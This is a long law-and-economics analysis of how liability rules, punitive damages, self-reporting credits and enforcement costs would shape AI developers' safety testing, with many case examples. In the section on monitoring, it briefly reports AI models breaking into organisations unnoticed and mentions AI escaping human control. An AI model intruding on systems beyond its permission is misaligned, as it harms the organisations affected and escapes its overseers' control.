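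### When the company cannot pay

A large penalty loses much of its deterrent effect against a judgment-proof company, which can't pay it in full. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. To them, owing $100,000 is no worse than owing $30,000, so they will take too little care and may take up activities they would avoid if they had to pay in full. Shavell's other example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

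He found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability because of the jump in cost that Cooter described. Under negligence, a company that takes enough care owes nothing, whereas under strict liability care only makes paying less likely. Under strict liability, a company buys the $2,000 sensor if 1.5 percent of its assets is more than $2,000, so it needs assets above about $133,000. Under negligence, the sensor removes the whole 2 percent chance of having to pay, so a company with just over $100,000 in assets buys it.

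MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, agrees with the ranking when care takes effort instead of money, as in Shavell's model, but finds that strict liability produces more care when care costs money. In the sensor example, negligence still does better if the $2,000 comes out of the company's assets, so the disagreement seems to depend on details of the models. Either way, both rules fail for a company with very little to lose.

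The aggravated tier suffers most, because its payments are the largest. In the invented example, a reckless developer with $150 million has a 0.2 chance of losing all of it and a 0.4 chance of paying only the base amount:

0.2 × $150 million + 0.4 × $100 million = $70 million

The careless developer still expects to pay $60 million, and the reckless developer now expects to pay only $10 million more. The fix costs $17 million but would save the reckless developer only $15 million, so the developer leaves the model as it is.

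Raising the extra penalty from $300 million to $3 billion wouldn't change this. Raising the chance of proving the base breach from 0.6 to 0.8 would, because the reckless developer would then expect to pay $90 million. For companies with few assets, a duty whose breach is easy to prove deters better than a harsh top penalty. Strict liability at $167 million also persuades this developer to fix the model, because its chance of losing everything is then 0.6 instead of 0.2.

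Companies can also make themselves judgment-proof. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) compared how many small firms operated in more and less hazardous American industries between 1967 and 1980. It estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations by about 20 percent. An AI developer might similarly leave its riskiest work to a subsidiary or a thinly funded contractor. Legislators could require insurance, but *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) warns that this can weaken a company's incentive to reduce risk when insurers can't observe how careful it is.

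### Weil's proposal: charge for the catastrophe in advance

Even the largest developer is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes, if a disaster is big enough. Weil argued in Noema that once a disaster is bad enough to bankrupt the company and exhaust its insurance, the company has no financial reason to care whether the disaster gets worse. He calls such risks uninsurable.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making the company pay before a catastrophe, when a related but smaller accident happens. He describes this as pulling the expected liability forward. The aim, according to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is for developers and deployers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

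Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion, so the expected harm is $1 billion. Its developer is worth $50 billion and can't lose more than that, so it expects to pay only $5 million for the disaster. But the model also has a 1 in 10 chance of a smaller accident, with the same cause, that does $50 million of damage. If a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages for the smaller accident, the developer expects to pay $1 billion for the risk of disaster, which gives it a reason to reduce that risk.

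The extra payment would depend on how dangerous the model was rather than how guilty the developer was. A careful developer of a very dangerous model would pay far more than the refrigeration company whose head of product ignored the memo, because a faulty cold store doesn't threaten millions of people. As Harvard College (2026) describes the framework, punitive damages would be added to strict liability and insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities.

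Weil's formula addresses a problem that the aggravated tier doesn't. A developer may know of a small chance of disaster, judge it worth taking, and persuade a jury that it wasn't reckless. The developer would still have to pay for the risk under the formula.

The obstacles are practical. Somebody has to estimate the 1 in 10,000, and experts disagree by large factors about the chance of an AI catastrophe. Awarding $10 billion for $50 million of damage is a ratio of 200 to 1, far above the single-digit ratios in *State Farm*. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. A legislature could avoid some of these difficulties by charging the money as a civil penalty instead.

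Developers might also prevent the small accidents without making the disaster less likely. Weil concedes this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, but argues that the formula should give heavy weight to how strongly the two risks are correlated. The developer should pay more if the precautions that prevent small accidents would also prevent the disaster.

The proposal works least well when no small accident comes first. If a small accident had only a 1 in 100 chance of happening in the hypothetical case, the court would have to award $100 billion, twice what the developer is worth. Weil accepts this limit in a post for the Institute for Law & AI. He also accepts that liability can't sensibly make a leading lab pay for harm that results when its progress pushes rivals to hurry.

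### Could the penalties deter too much?

Companies may respond to liability by giving up useful AI as well as dangerous AI. In Weil's summary, Frazier thinks it is too early to rely on existing tort law because the norms for AI are still forming. Frazier also argues that differing state rules would stifle innovation and put small developers at a disadvantage, and that judges and state governments lack the expertise to apply liability consistently. Weil answers that developers will still have strong reasons to invest in AI even if they pay for all the harm it does, provided it is as beneficial as he and Frazier expect. He also thinks strict liability avoids much of the variation between states, because it does not list safety steps that each state could set differently.

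Weil's answer is right if developers also collect most of the benefits, but often they won't. If a medical model saves lives but its developer earns only a small fee for each patient, charging the developer for every death the model causes could make it unprofitable even though it does far more good than harm. This supports a moderate base payment, or subsidies, more than it supports requiring proof of guilt.

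Lyons is more concerned about the businesses that use AI. He argues that special liability for AI decisions discourages companies from using AI where it could do the most good, since software can be less biased than people and is easier to test and correct. Suppose a bank's staff wrongly reject 50 of every 1,000 loan applicants and its software would wrongly reject 20. If the bank must pay $10,000 for each mistake by the software but rarely pays for mistakes by staff, using the software would cost it $200,000 in liability for every 1,000 applicants. The bank therefore keeps its staff, who wrongly reject 30 more applicants than the software would.

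This objection is strong against a base tier that applies only to AI, but it has little force against one that covers the same harm however the bank makes its decisions. A legislature could also reserve AI-specific duties for things people can't do, such as sending 700 agents to attack a server.

An aggravated tier could make companies overspend on safety. The reckless developer in the invented example saves $30 million by fixing its model, so it might spend $25 million to prevent $20 million of expected harm. The economist Peter Diamond reaches a similar result in a study of reckless disregard. If a rational company already bears all the costs of its conduct, any punitive damages make the outcome less efficient. If compensation falls short of those costs, punitive damages can make the outcome more efficient.

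The legal definition of recklessness limits the damage, because leaving a model alone may be a justified risk if the fix costs more than the harm it would prevent. A developer that turns down a $25 million fix for that reason shouldn't owe the heavier penalty, and without that penalty the fix would save the developer only $12 million. So the aggravated tier discourages little of value if courts apply the definition accurately.

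A jury that has just seen the victims may think that any known risk was unjustified, and companies will spend money to protect themselves against that. If a careful developer has a 5 percent chance of a jury wrongly finding it reckless, the extra $300 million adds $15 million to its expected payment. Sarel, in *Restraining ChatGPT*, warns of a related effect in EU proposals that tied liability to regulatory duties, where companies might do more than the regulations require only to avoid being sued. Polinsky and Shavell write that punitive damages against a corporation often fall on shareholders and customers and don't lead it to punish the employees responsible.

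The limited evidence on innovation suggests that the amount of liability matters. Viscusi and Moore, in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), compared American manufacturers with different liability costs. Low and moderate costs were associated with more product research, and very high costs with less. At the average level in their sample, liability raised research intensity by 15 percent. One explanation is that companies did research to make their products safer. These companies made physical goods decades ago, so we don't know at what level liability would start to reduce AI research.

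### Do strict liability and punitive damages change behaviour?

There is little evidence that punitive damages make companies safer. In *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations*, Viscusi (1998) compared states that allowed them with the few that did not, on measures such as toxic releases and accidental deaths. He found no sign of a deterrent effect. Eisenberg replied in *Measuring the Deterrent Effect of Punitive Damages* (1998) that the comparison could not have detected a realistic effect.

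Eisenberg's criticism is convincing, partly because so few states lacked punitive damages. A company that sells nationwide also faces juries in other states, so it has reason to fear punitive damages even if its factory is in a state that bans them. Landes and Posner also looked at reported cases in the 1980s and found that punitive awards appeared to be rare except for intentional wrongs. Rare penalties may still deter companies, but a comparison of states is unlikely to show the effect.

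Rubin and Shepherd, in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007), studied changes in state law between 1981 and 2000. They found fewer accidental deaths, excluding motor vehicle deaths, in states that had made punitive damages harder to prove or capped damages for pain and suffering. Reforms that deducted a victim's insurance payouts from damages were associated with more deaths, but the reforms overall were associated with about 24,000 fewer. Rubin and Shepherd suggest that lower liability makes safety products and medical care cheaper and gives potential victims more reason to be careful. But states chose their own reforms, so other differences between them may explain some of the result.

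A study of small aircraft offers clearer evidence about victims' care. In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents involving small planes at least 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found that a plane's chance of an accident fell by about 13.6 percent when this liability ended, and attributed the drop to owners flying less and investing more in safety. AI harms to strangers probably wouldn't follow this pattern, because a pilot can do a lot to avoid a crash but a bystander can do very little to stop an AI agent from stealing their data.

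The best evidence for a no-fault base tier comes from pollution. Under the federal Superfund law, companies must pay to clean up contaminated sites even if they were careful. In 1998 the Supreme Court made it harder to charge parent companies for their subsidiaries' clean-up costs, which changed the law more in some parts of the country than in others. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared factories before and after the ruling. Toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 percent at subsidiaries whose parents had gained protection. The increase came mainly from lower spending on pollution controls, not higher production. In Shavell's terms, the factories took less care but kept their activity level about the same.

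## Do penalties for known risks discourage companies from testing?

Penalties for recklessness can discourage testing, because a company can be reckless only if it was aware of a risk, and companies become aware of risks by testing. The size of this effect depends mostly on how much a company that never tests would have to pay.

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, are about to release similar models. Each model has a 1 in 5 chance of containing a flaw that will cause $100 million of harm. A $2 million test would reveal the flaw, and a $30 million repair would remove it. Alder runs the test and Birch does not.

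If Alder finds the flaw and releases the model anyway, a claimant can use the test report to prove that Alder knew of the danger, and perhaps that the flaw caused the harm. If Birch's model has the same flaw and does the same damage, the claimant has no such report, and Birch's managers can truthfully say they knew of no flaw. Alder may owe the heavier penalty, while Birch owes the base penalty, or nothing under a recklessness-only rule.

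Alder can avoid this by repairing the model, so the law does not punish testing itself. But a company that tests must either pay for any repairs the test shows are needed or risk the heavier penalty. The table shows the average cost of each choice, including the test, the repair and liability. It assumes that courts always identify the responsible company and treat a developer that never tested as unaware of the risk. Under the tiered rule, the company again pays $100 million, plus $300 million if it was reckless.

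| Rule | Never tests | Tests and repairs any flaw | Tests and ignores any flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability at $100 million | $20 million | $8 million | $22 million |
| Negligence, if skipping the test counts as careless | $20 million | $8 million | $22 million |
| Negligence, if the court considers only what the developer knew | Nothing | $8 million | $22 million |
| Recklessness only at $400 million | Nothing | $8 million | $82 million |
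| Tiered rule | $20 million | $8 million | $82 million |

Testing and repairing is Birch's cheapest choice under the tiered rule, because it has to pay for the harm whatever it knew. If the rule penalized only recklessness, the cheapest choice would be not to test. The tiered rule's incentive to test weakens if companies often escape the base penalty. If only 3 in 10 such harms led to a payment, Birch would expect to pay $6 million without testing, less than the $8 million cost of testing and repairing.

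### How liability affects the value of knowing

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, analysed this choice in general terms. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, summarise the result that strict liability gives companies the socially best incentive to learn about a risk, while under negligence the incentive depends on the details of the rule. A company that bears all the harm gains as much from good information as society does. Under negligence, one such detail is whether the court asks only how careful the company was or also whether it should have found out more, which is why the two negligence rows in the table differ.

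Insurance can discourage testing. An insured company that doesn't know its own risk can pay a premium based on the average. If it learns that its product is dangerous, it may have to pay more for insurance or precautions. Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that knowledge about risk can therefore have negative value for a risk-averse company, even if the knowledge is free. This probably matters more for small deployers than for the largest developers, which can absorb more risk themselves.

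Strict liability also relies on developers being able to use what they learn. Choi (2024) points out in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that if they do not know how to avoid harm at a reasonable cost, strict liability only penalises them for releasing the system. Someone who thinks AI is not ready for release might welcome that.

### When policing raises a company's own bill

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, pointed out that even strict liability can discourage a company from monitoring its staff. Monitoring deters some wrongdoing, which reduces the company's liability, but it also uncovers wrongs that the authorities would otherwise have missed, which increases it. If the second effect is larger, the company is better off not monitoring.

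Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, give an example. Without monitoring, employees commit five wrongs and the authorities detect each with a probability of 1/5. With monitoring, employees commit only three, but the probability of detection rises to 1/2. If the fine for each detected wrong is F, the company expects to pay:

- without monitoring, 5 × 1/5 × F = F
- with monitoring, 3 × 1/2 × F = 1.5F, plus the cost of monitoring

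A higher fine only widens the gap.

Even when monitoring reduces the company's expected fines, the reduction may be smaller than the harm monitoring prevents. In a second example, monitoring cuts the number of wrongs from five to two and raises the probability of detection from 1/5 to 1/3. If each wrong does harm h, monitoring saves society 3h. A fine of 3h per detected wrong would make the company pay, on average, for the harm that remains, but monitoring would then reduce its expected fines by only h. The fine would have to be 9h for the company to gain as much as society does, and a fine that high would lead it to spend too much on other precautions and produce too little.

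Developers that monitor AI agents face a similar problem. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed, so a developer that searches its logs may find incidents that nobody else would. Monitoring agents could also prevent less harm than monitoring employees, who may behave better because they fear being caught. With an agent, monitoring reduces harm only if someone acts on the results, for example by stopping the agent or retraining the model.

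### Society's reliance on developers to find the dangers

Ramakrishnan argues that liability after the event can be counterproductive for frontier AI, because society depends on developers to discover the risks. A few companies hold most of the expertise, and some of the worst dangers, such as AI systems that escape human control, are still poorly understood. Makers of cars and chemicals have similar reasons to avoid incriminating test results, but US regulators can investigate car defects and order tests of chemicals. US AI developers face no comparable regime.

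He thinks strict liability would solve at most part of the problem. Proof that a company knew of a danger would still expose it to punitive damages, so keeping records would remain risky. Strict liability might also give companies more reason to hide what caused a harm. Suppose a developer can either run a model on its own servers, where it can log what users do, or publish it for anyone to download. If a criminal uses the downloaded model in a cyberattack, the victims may be unable to prove which model was used. This gives the developer a reason to publish the model, the riskier option, under either rule. A jury might hold that choice against the developer under negligence, but under strict liability the choice does not affect whether the developer is at fault.

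Testing can also help a company in court, and too little can hurt it. In *Raine*, the family alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly and that the model passed. A developer therefore has good reason to run the tests a jury would expect. It has much less reason to look for dangers that nobody outside the company has thought of, though at the frontier those are the ones society most needs it to find.

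### A base duty to test and report

A legislature could make testing part of the base duty, so that Birch would owe a penalty for skipping the test even if its model turned out to be harmless. Testing and repairing costs $8 million on average in the example, so the penalty must be higher than that if skipping the test has no other legal consequence. A maximum of $1 million, like California's for its reporting duties, would be too low. The heavier penalty for known risks would still be needed to make developers repair what they find.

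Deciding which test to require is difficult. A company could satisfy a vague duty with a test unlikely to find anything, and a precise duty may be out of date when the next model arrives. Arlen and Kraakman think even a poorly specified duty to monitor is usually better than none, because strict liability may produce no monitoring at all. They also note that courts can check equipment more easily than human effort. A court can check a log to see whether monitoring software was running, but it would struggle to judge how hard a team tried to make a model misbehave.

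Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators consider extra damages when a developer harms someone and either did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident or did not employ competent independent evaluators. This would not require a statutory list of tests. A court could easily establish whether a developer hired evaluators, although the parties could still argue about whether those evaluators were independent enough.

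### Treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge

A company cannot always escape liability by choosing not to find out. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, copied a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB. It then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying, and he missed SEB's American patent. Liability for inducing others to infringe a patent requires knowledge, but in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) the US Supreme Court held Pentalpha liable because it had deliberately avoided finding out.

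The justices held that ignorance counts as knowledge only if the defendant believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth. Birch would probably not meet the first condition even if a manager had cancelled the test to avoid seeing the results, because a 1 in 5 chance of a flaw is not a high probability.

But an aggravated tier that starts at recklessness does not require proof that Birch knew of the flaw. Its managers could be reckless if they knew that models of this kind often had such flaws, knew that a cheap test was available, and released the model anyway. Saving $2 million is a poor reason to run a 20 percent risk of causing $100 million of harm. A statute could explicitly define recklessness to include refusing to run a recognised test while aware of a serious risk. Not testing would then protect only companies that did not suspect a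 problem, or whose suspicions nobody can prove.

### Lower penalties for companies that report themselves

Arlen and Kraakman recommend a high standard penalty, with a large reduction for companies that monitor, investigate and report. The reduced penalty should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection when companies police themselves properly, so that these companies still pay for the harm they cause.

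In their example with five wrongs, suppose each wrong does $10 million of harm and monitoring costs $5 million. The reduced penalty is $10 million divided by 1/2, or $20 million per detected wrong. A company that monitors expects to pay 3 × 1/2 × $20 million in penalties plus $5 million for monitoring, or $35 million. If the standard penalty is $40 million, a company that does not monitor expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × $40 million, or $40 million, so monitoring is cheaper.

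A tiered statute can include such a reduction. Even if the full $400 million penalty were cut by 75 percent, ignoring the flaw would cost Alder $22 million, while repairing it would cost $8 million. This comparison assumes that Alder is certain to be caught, so a legislature should be more cautious about cutting the heavier penalty than the base penalty.

Companies must also be able to rely on the reduction. Arlen and Kraakman criticised the federal sentencing guidelines of the 1990s because a company could lose its credit for monitoring if it was slow to report, or if a senior manager took part in the crime. A company that feared losing the credit had less reason to monitor. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Turning Corporate Criminals into Corporate Cops*, Arlen warned that companies would stop reporting themselves if the authorities always enforced the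 law to its full extent.

### Legal privilege for audits

Lawmakers can also encourage companies to look for problems by keeping the findings out of court. By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had created some form of privilege for environmental audits, according to Arlen and Kraakman. Some states also gave companies immunity for violations that they found, disclosed and corrected.

Privilege directly reduces the danger that an audit will increase a company's liability, but it can also hide the evidence needed to prove that an aggravated tier applies. If Alder's test report were privileged, a claimant might be unable to prove that Alder knew about the flaw, and Alder could ignore the flaw almost as safely as if it had never tested.

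A narrower rule would suit a tiered statute better. It could bar claimants from using a test report to prove a breach of the base duty if the company promptly disclosed the danger and corrected it, but allow the report as evidence of recklessness if the company did neither. Claimants would also need a right to see the report, since otherwise nobody outside the company could tell which part of the rule applied.

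### What happened when the EPA rewarded disclosure

Environmental law offers some evidence about how companies respond. Under a policy adopted in 1995, the EPA waives the part of a civil penalty that reflects the seriousness of a violation if the company found the problem through an audit or compliance system, disclosed it promptly and corrected it. A company that found the problem some other way can get that part reduced by 75 percent. The EPA can still recover what the company gained by not complying, and the policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed violations at more than 2,700 facilities.

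Those totals do not show that the policy uncovered serious pollution. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the typical disclosure was minor, and more often about reporting than emissions. A company may be willing to disclose a missing form but not a leak.

Short and Toffel found in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement measures, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), they found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. But in a 2011 study of Michigan factories, Evans, Liu and Stafford found no significant long-run effect of audits on compliance with hazardous waste rules.

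Companies chose whether to audit and disclose, so some of the improvement may reflect better-run companies being more likely to do so. The link between enforcement and disclosure is more useful for AI because it suggests that lower penalties work best when a company thinks someone else might find the problem anyway.

### What a statute cannot do without a regulator

Legislators can write a tiered rule that penalizes skipping a test, defines recklessness and reduces the penalty for self-reporting, and courts can apply it. But courts are poorly placed to choose tests for models that do not exist yet, or to inspect a developer that has reported nothing. A regulator could update the required tests as models change and inspect a sample of developers whether or not anything had gone wrong.

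Ramakrishnan doubts that changes to liability alone can overcome the incentive not to know about risks. In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that the United States should regulate AI by building on tort law, because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought they were emerging. He now wants the law to require frontier developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to give government officials or independent private firms the power to check that they do.

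## How costly is each tier to enforce?

A tiered rule saves money only if claimants and regulators can win at the base tier without paying for the investigation that the aggravated tier requires. Several American laws already pair a cheap claim with a more expensive one, including Illinois's biometric data law, the federal robocall law, and copyright law. All three set amounts that a claimant can collect without proving a loss.

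### $1,000 or $5,000 for a fingerprint

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), passed in 2008, requires companies to get people's written consent before collecting their fingerprints or face scans. The Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/20* lets a person recover $1,000 from a company that broke the rules negligently and $5,000 from one that did so recklessly or intentionally, or their actual loss if that is higher. A company that loses may also have to pay the claimant's legal fees. The lower tier formally requires negligence, but a company that never asked for consent has little defence.

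The Illinois Supreme Court decided in 2019 that claimants under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) need not show any injury beyond the violation. Claimants had filed more than 2,000 suits by August 2023, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *U.S. District Court Holds That BIPA's Liquidated Damages Are Discretionary* (2023).

One was *Rogers v. BNSF Railway Company* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2022). The railway had hired a vendor to run automatic gates at its Illinois freight yards, which scanned truck drivers' fingerprints. Nobody told the drivers why the system kept the prints or for how long, or asked for their written consent. The jury had to decide how many violations there were and how blameworthy BNSF was, and in about an hour it found 45,600 violations, all reckless or intentional. The judge multiplied that number by $5,000 and entered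 judgment for $228 million.

If the jury had found only negligence, the total would have been $45.6 million. Proving more than negligence was therefore worth $182.4 million to the drivers as a group, but only $4,000 to each of them. Few lawyers would question a railway's managers under oath for $4,000. The class action made the higher tier worth proving because one investigation served every claim. The jury deliberated for only an hour, but the case had been in federal court since 2019, so the proof may still have been expensive.

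### What is one violation?

In February 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court held in *Cothron v. White Castle* that a company breaks the law with every scan, not only the first. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively*, White Castle had warned of "annihilative liability" for companies whose staff scan a fingerprint to start each shift. An employee who scans in and out on 250 days makes 500 scans, for which damages would be $500,000 at the negligent rate and $2.5 million at the reckless rate. Kelley Drye's *Waters No Less Rocky After Landmark BIPA Settlement* points out that the *Rogers* award could have been many times larger, because the jury counted people, not scans.

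BNSF could also use *Cothron* to challenge the judgment. The justices remarked that damages seemed to be discretionary, because the act provides that a claimant "may" recover the fixed sums. In June 2023 the trial judge agreed. He upheld the finding of recklessness or intent but cancelled the $228 million award and ordered a second trial for a jury to set the amount. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that he gave no guidance on what those jurors should consider. The parties instead settled for $75 million, or about $1,645 per violation before legal fees, which is much closer to the negligent rate than the reckless one.

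Fixed sums keep enforcement costs low because nobody has to argue about the amount. BIPA lost part of that advantage when the amount became discretionary and the parties faced another trial.

The justices had invited legislators to reconsider the damages, according to DLA Piper's *Seventh Circuit holds BIPA's 2024 damages amendment applies retroactively* (2026). An August 2024 amendment limited each person to one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same data by the same method, and set a similar limit for repeated disclosures to the same recipient. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the amendment to cases already pending, because it changed only the damages and not the standard of liability.

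For the employee with 500 scans, the counting rule changed the total by a factor of 500, and the company's state of mind by a factor of five. An AI statute that sets a penalty "per violation" has the same problem on a larger scale. If a developer releases a chatbot without a required safeguard, the violation could be the release, each day on the market, each user or each conversation. Unless the statute specifies which, the parties will spend more money arguing over how to count violations than over what the managers knew.

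### $500 a call, or $1,500 if wilful

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 lets people who receive illegal robocalls or junk faxes collect $500 for each one without proving fault. The caller has to prove consent, so a claimant can often prove the base claim with little more than phone records. If the caller acted "willfully or knowingly", the judge may raise the award to as much as $1,500.

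Congress set the $500 in damages partly to encourage private suits, because a single unwanted call costs the recipient almost nothing, according to the law firm Severson & Werson's account of a 2013 case. In that case, the Illinois Supreme Court held that the $500 was not punitive and that insurance could therefore cover it. Many states do not let insurers pay punitive damages. A claimant suing a small business may therefore prefer not to prove wilfulness if that would release the insurer, the only party with money.

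A case against the satellite television company Dish Network shows how a claimant can prove the higher tier at moderate cost. In 2017 a jury found that one of Dish's dealers had made 51,119 calls to numbers that telemarketers were barred from calling, and set damages at $400 a call. The judge then decided that Dish had acted wilfully and tripled the total to $61.3 million. Dish had promised the attorneys general of 46 states in 2009 that it would supervise its dealers, and had received complaints about this dealer. Documents that regulators and customers had already sent to Dish provided much of the evidence that would otherwise have had to come from a search for internal memos.

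Judges disagree about what "willfully" means here. Some require that the caller knew the call was illegal, while others require only that the caller meant to make it. Under the second reading, almost every robocall is willful, so the higher tier costs nothing extra to prove but fails to distinguish an honest mistake from a deliberate violation.

Damages under the base tier can become enormous even without a finding of wilfulness. ViSalus, a marketing company, owed $925 million for about 1.85 million illegal calls, at $500 each. The trial judge declined to increase that amount. In 2022 a federal appeals court told him to consider whether the total was unconstitutionally large. A cap on total damages would have avoided that dispute.

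### Anthropic and the authors

Copyright law has three levels of damages, and each side has to prove, at its own expense, the facts that would help it. An infringer normally owes $750 to $30,000 for each work, regardless of fault, and a jury can choose any amount in that range. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the copyright owner proves that the infringement was wilful. The minimum falls to $200 if the infringer proves that it did not know, and had no reason to believe, that it was infringing.

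In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the company for copying their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI models on the books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. He left damages, including whether the infringement was wilful, for a trial that December. In September Anthropic agreed to settle for about $1.5 billion.

| Amount per book | Total for about 482,000 books |
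| --- | --- |
| Ordinary minimum, $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement, about $3,000 | $1.5 billion |
| Ordinary maximum, $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Wilful maximum, $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

The authors never had to prove wilfulness, but the possibility that they might was part of what they were selling. Suppose both sides expected a jury to award $750 a book if the infringement was not wilful and $7,500 if it was, and put the chance of a wilful finding at one in three. The expected award is then

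⅔ × $750 + ⅓ × $7,500 = $3,000

These expectations are invented, and the wilful tier was not the only pressure on Anthropic, since a jury could have awarded $14.5 billion without it. The settlement shows that an aggravated tier can affect what a company pays before anyone bears the cost of proving that the company's conduct met it. However, a company that is confident it acted innocently may also settle if losing would bankrupt it, and its payment then has little to do with blame. A lower maximum, or a fixed multiple of the base amount, would make this less likely.

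### New York City's easy duty

New York City's Local Law 144 imposes a simple duty with small penalties. Since July 2023, employers that use certain software to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary on their website and notify applicants. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Applicants cannot sue under the law, so enforcement depends on the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

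Anybody can check whether a summary is online. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. But they could not say that the other employers had broken the law, because the law covers software only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether that describes its own hiring. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, because it gave the software's score more weight than any other factor, and an outsider can't see how much weight a hiring manager gave a score.

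The researchers call this "null compliance." A missing report is evidence of a breach only if the investigator also knows that the duty applied. Investigators could easily see whether a report existed, but this was of little use because whether the duty applied depended on a fact inside the company.

Employers also had a financial reason not to publish. One violation a day for a year costs at most $547,500, and a discrimination suit based on a bad audit could cost much more. A common rule of thumb treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the most favoured group's rate as a sign of possible discrimination. If 50 percent of men pass a screening tool, for example, at least 40 percent of women should. Nearly all the published audits reported rates above that threshold. The software may have been that fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private.

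The state comptroller examined the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), three-quarters of the test calls that the comptroller's auditors made to the city's hotline never reached the right department. City staff had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff had not followed the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools.

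So a breach that is easy to prove can still go unpunished if nobody competent is looking for it. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that the law still led some employers to avoid the software altogether, even without enforcement. That reduces the risk from biased software, but employers that return to human screening are not necessarily fairer.

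Lawmakers could fix much of this by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a yearly statement of which hiring software it uses and whether the law covers that software. Failing to file would itself be a breach, and a false statement would be evidence for an aggravated tier, because somebody had to sign it.

### A short record for the newer AI laws

None of the four main AI laws discussed earlier had produced a widely reported penalty by early December 2026. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, and the July amendments to the AI Act postponed many duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

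An early dispute under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, suggests that the duty of AI companies to follow their own safety frameworks will be expensive to enforce. In February, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if such a model could also work autonomously for long periods. Neither argument depended on what managers were thinking, but the state would still have to litigate what OpenAI's framework meant.

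Enforcement in Texas will be hard to judge from court records, because companies that fix a violation within the 60-day cure period never appear in them. A lack of suits could mean that companies are complying, that they fix problems after a warning, or that nobody is checking.

A state may be slow to enforce a law when only its attorney general can sue, as Texas's biometric law suggests. The law allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, far more than Illinois's BIPA, but it was more than a decade old when the state brought its first suit, against Meta, in 2022. Meta agreed in 2024 to pay $1.4 billion. A private right of action gets a base tier enforced, but the people who sue choose cases for the money in them. BIPA lets individuals sue, and it produced thousands of suits, many against employers whose time clocks had harmed nobody.

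### Can an agency impose the penalty itself?

A regulator can collect a base penalty most cheaply by imposing it after a hearing before the agency's own judge. The U.S. Supreme Court restricted this practice in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). It held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud in-house, because the Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in the kinds of suits that courts of law traditionally heard. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the decision might call into question more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose penalties. The bank regulators' three tiers of in-house penalties raise the same issue.

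In June 2026 the Court allowed a different procedure by eight votes to one. The Federal Communications Commission had ordered phone companies to pay penalties for failing to protect customers' location data, including about $57 million from AT&T. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the orders were constitutional because they did not bind anyone. A company that refuses to pay owes nothing until the Justice Department sues and wins before a jury, which decides the case without giving weight to the agency's findings. Until then, the company owes no interest, and the agency cannot use the unpaid order against it in other proceedings.

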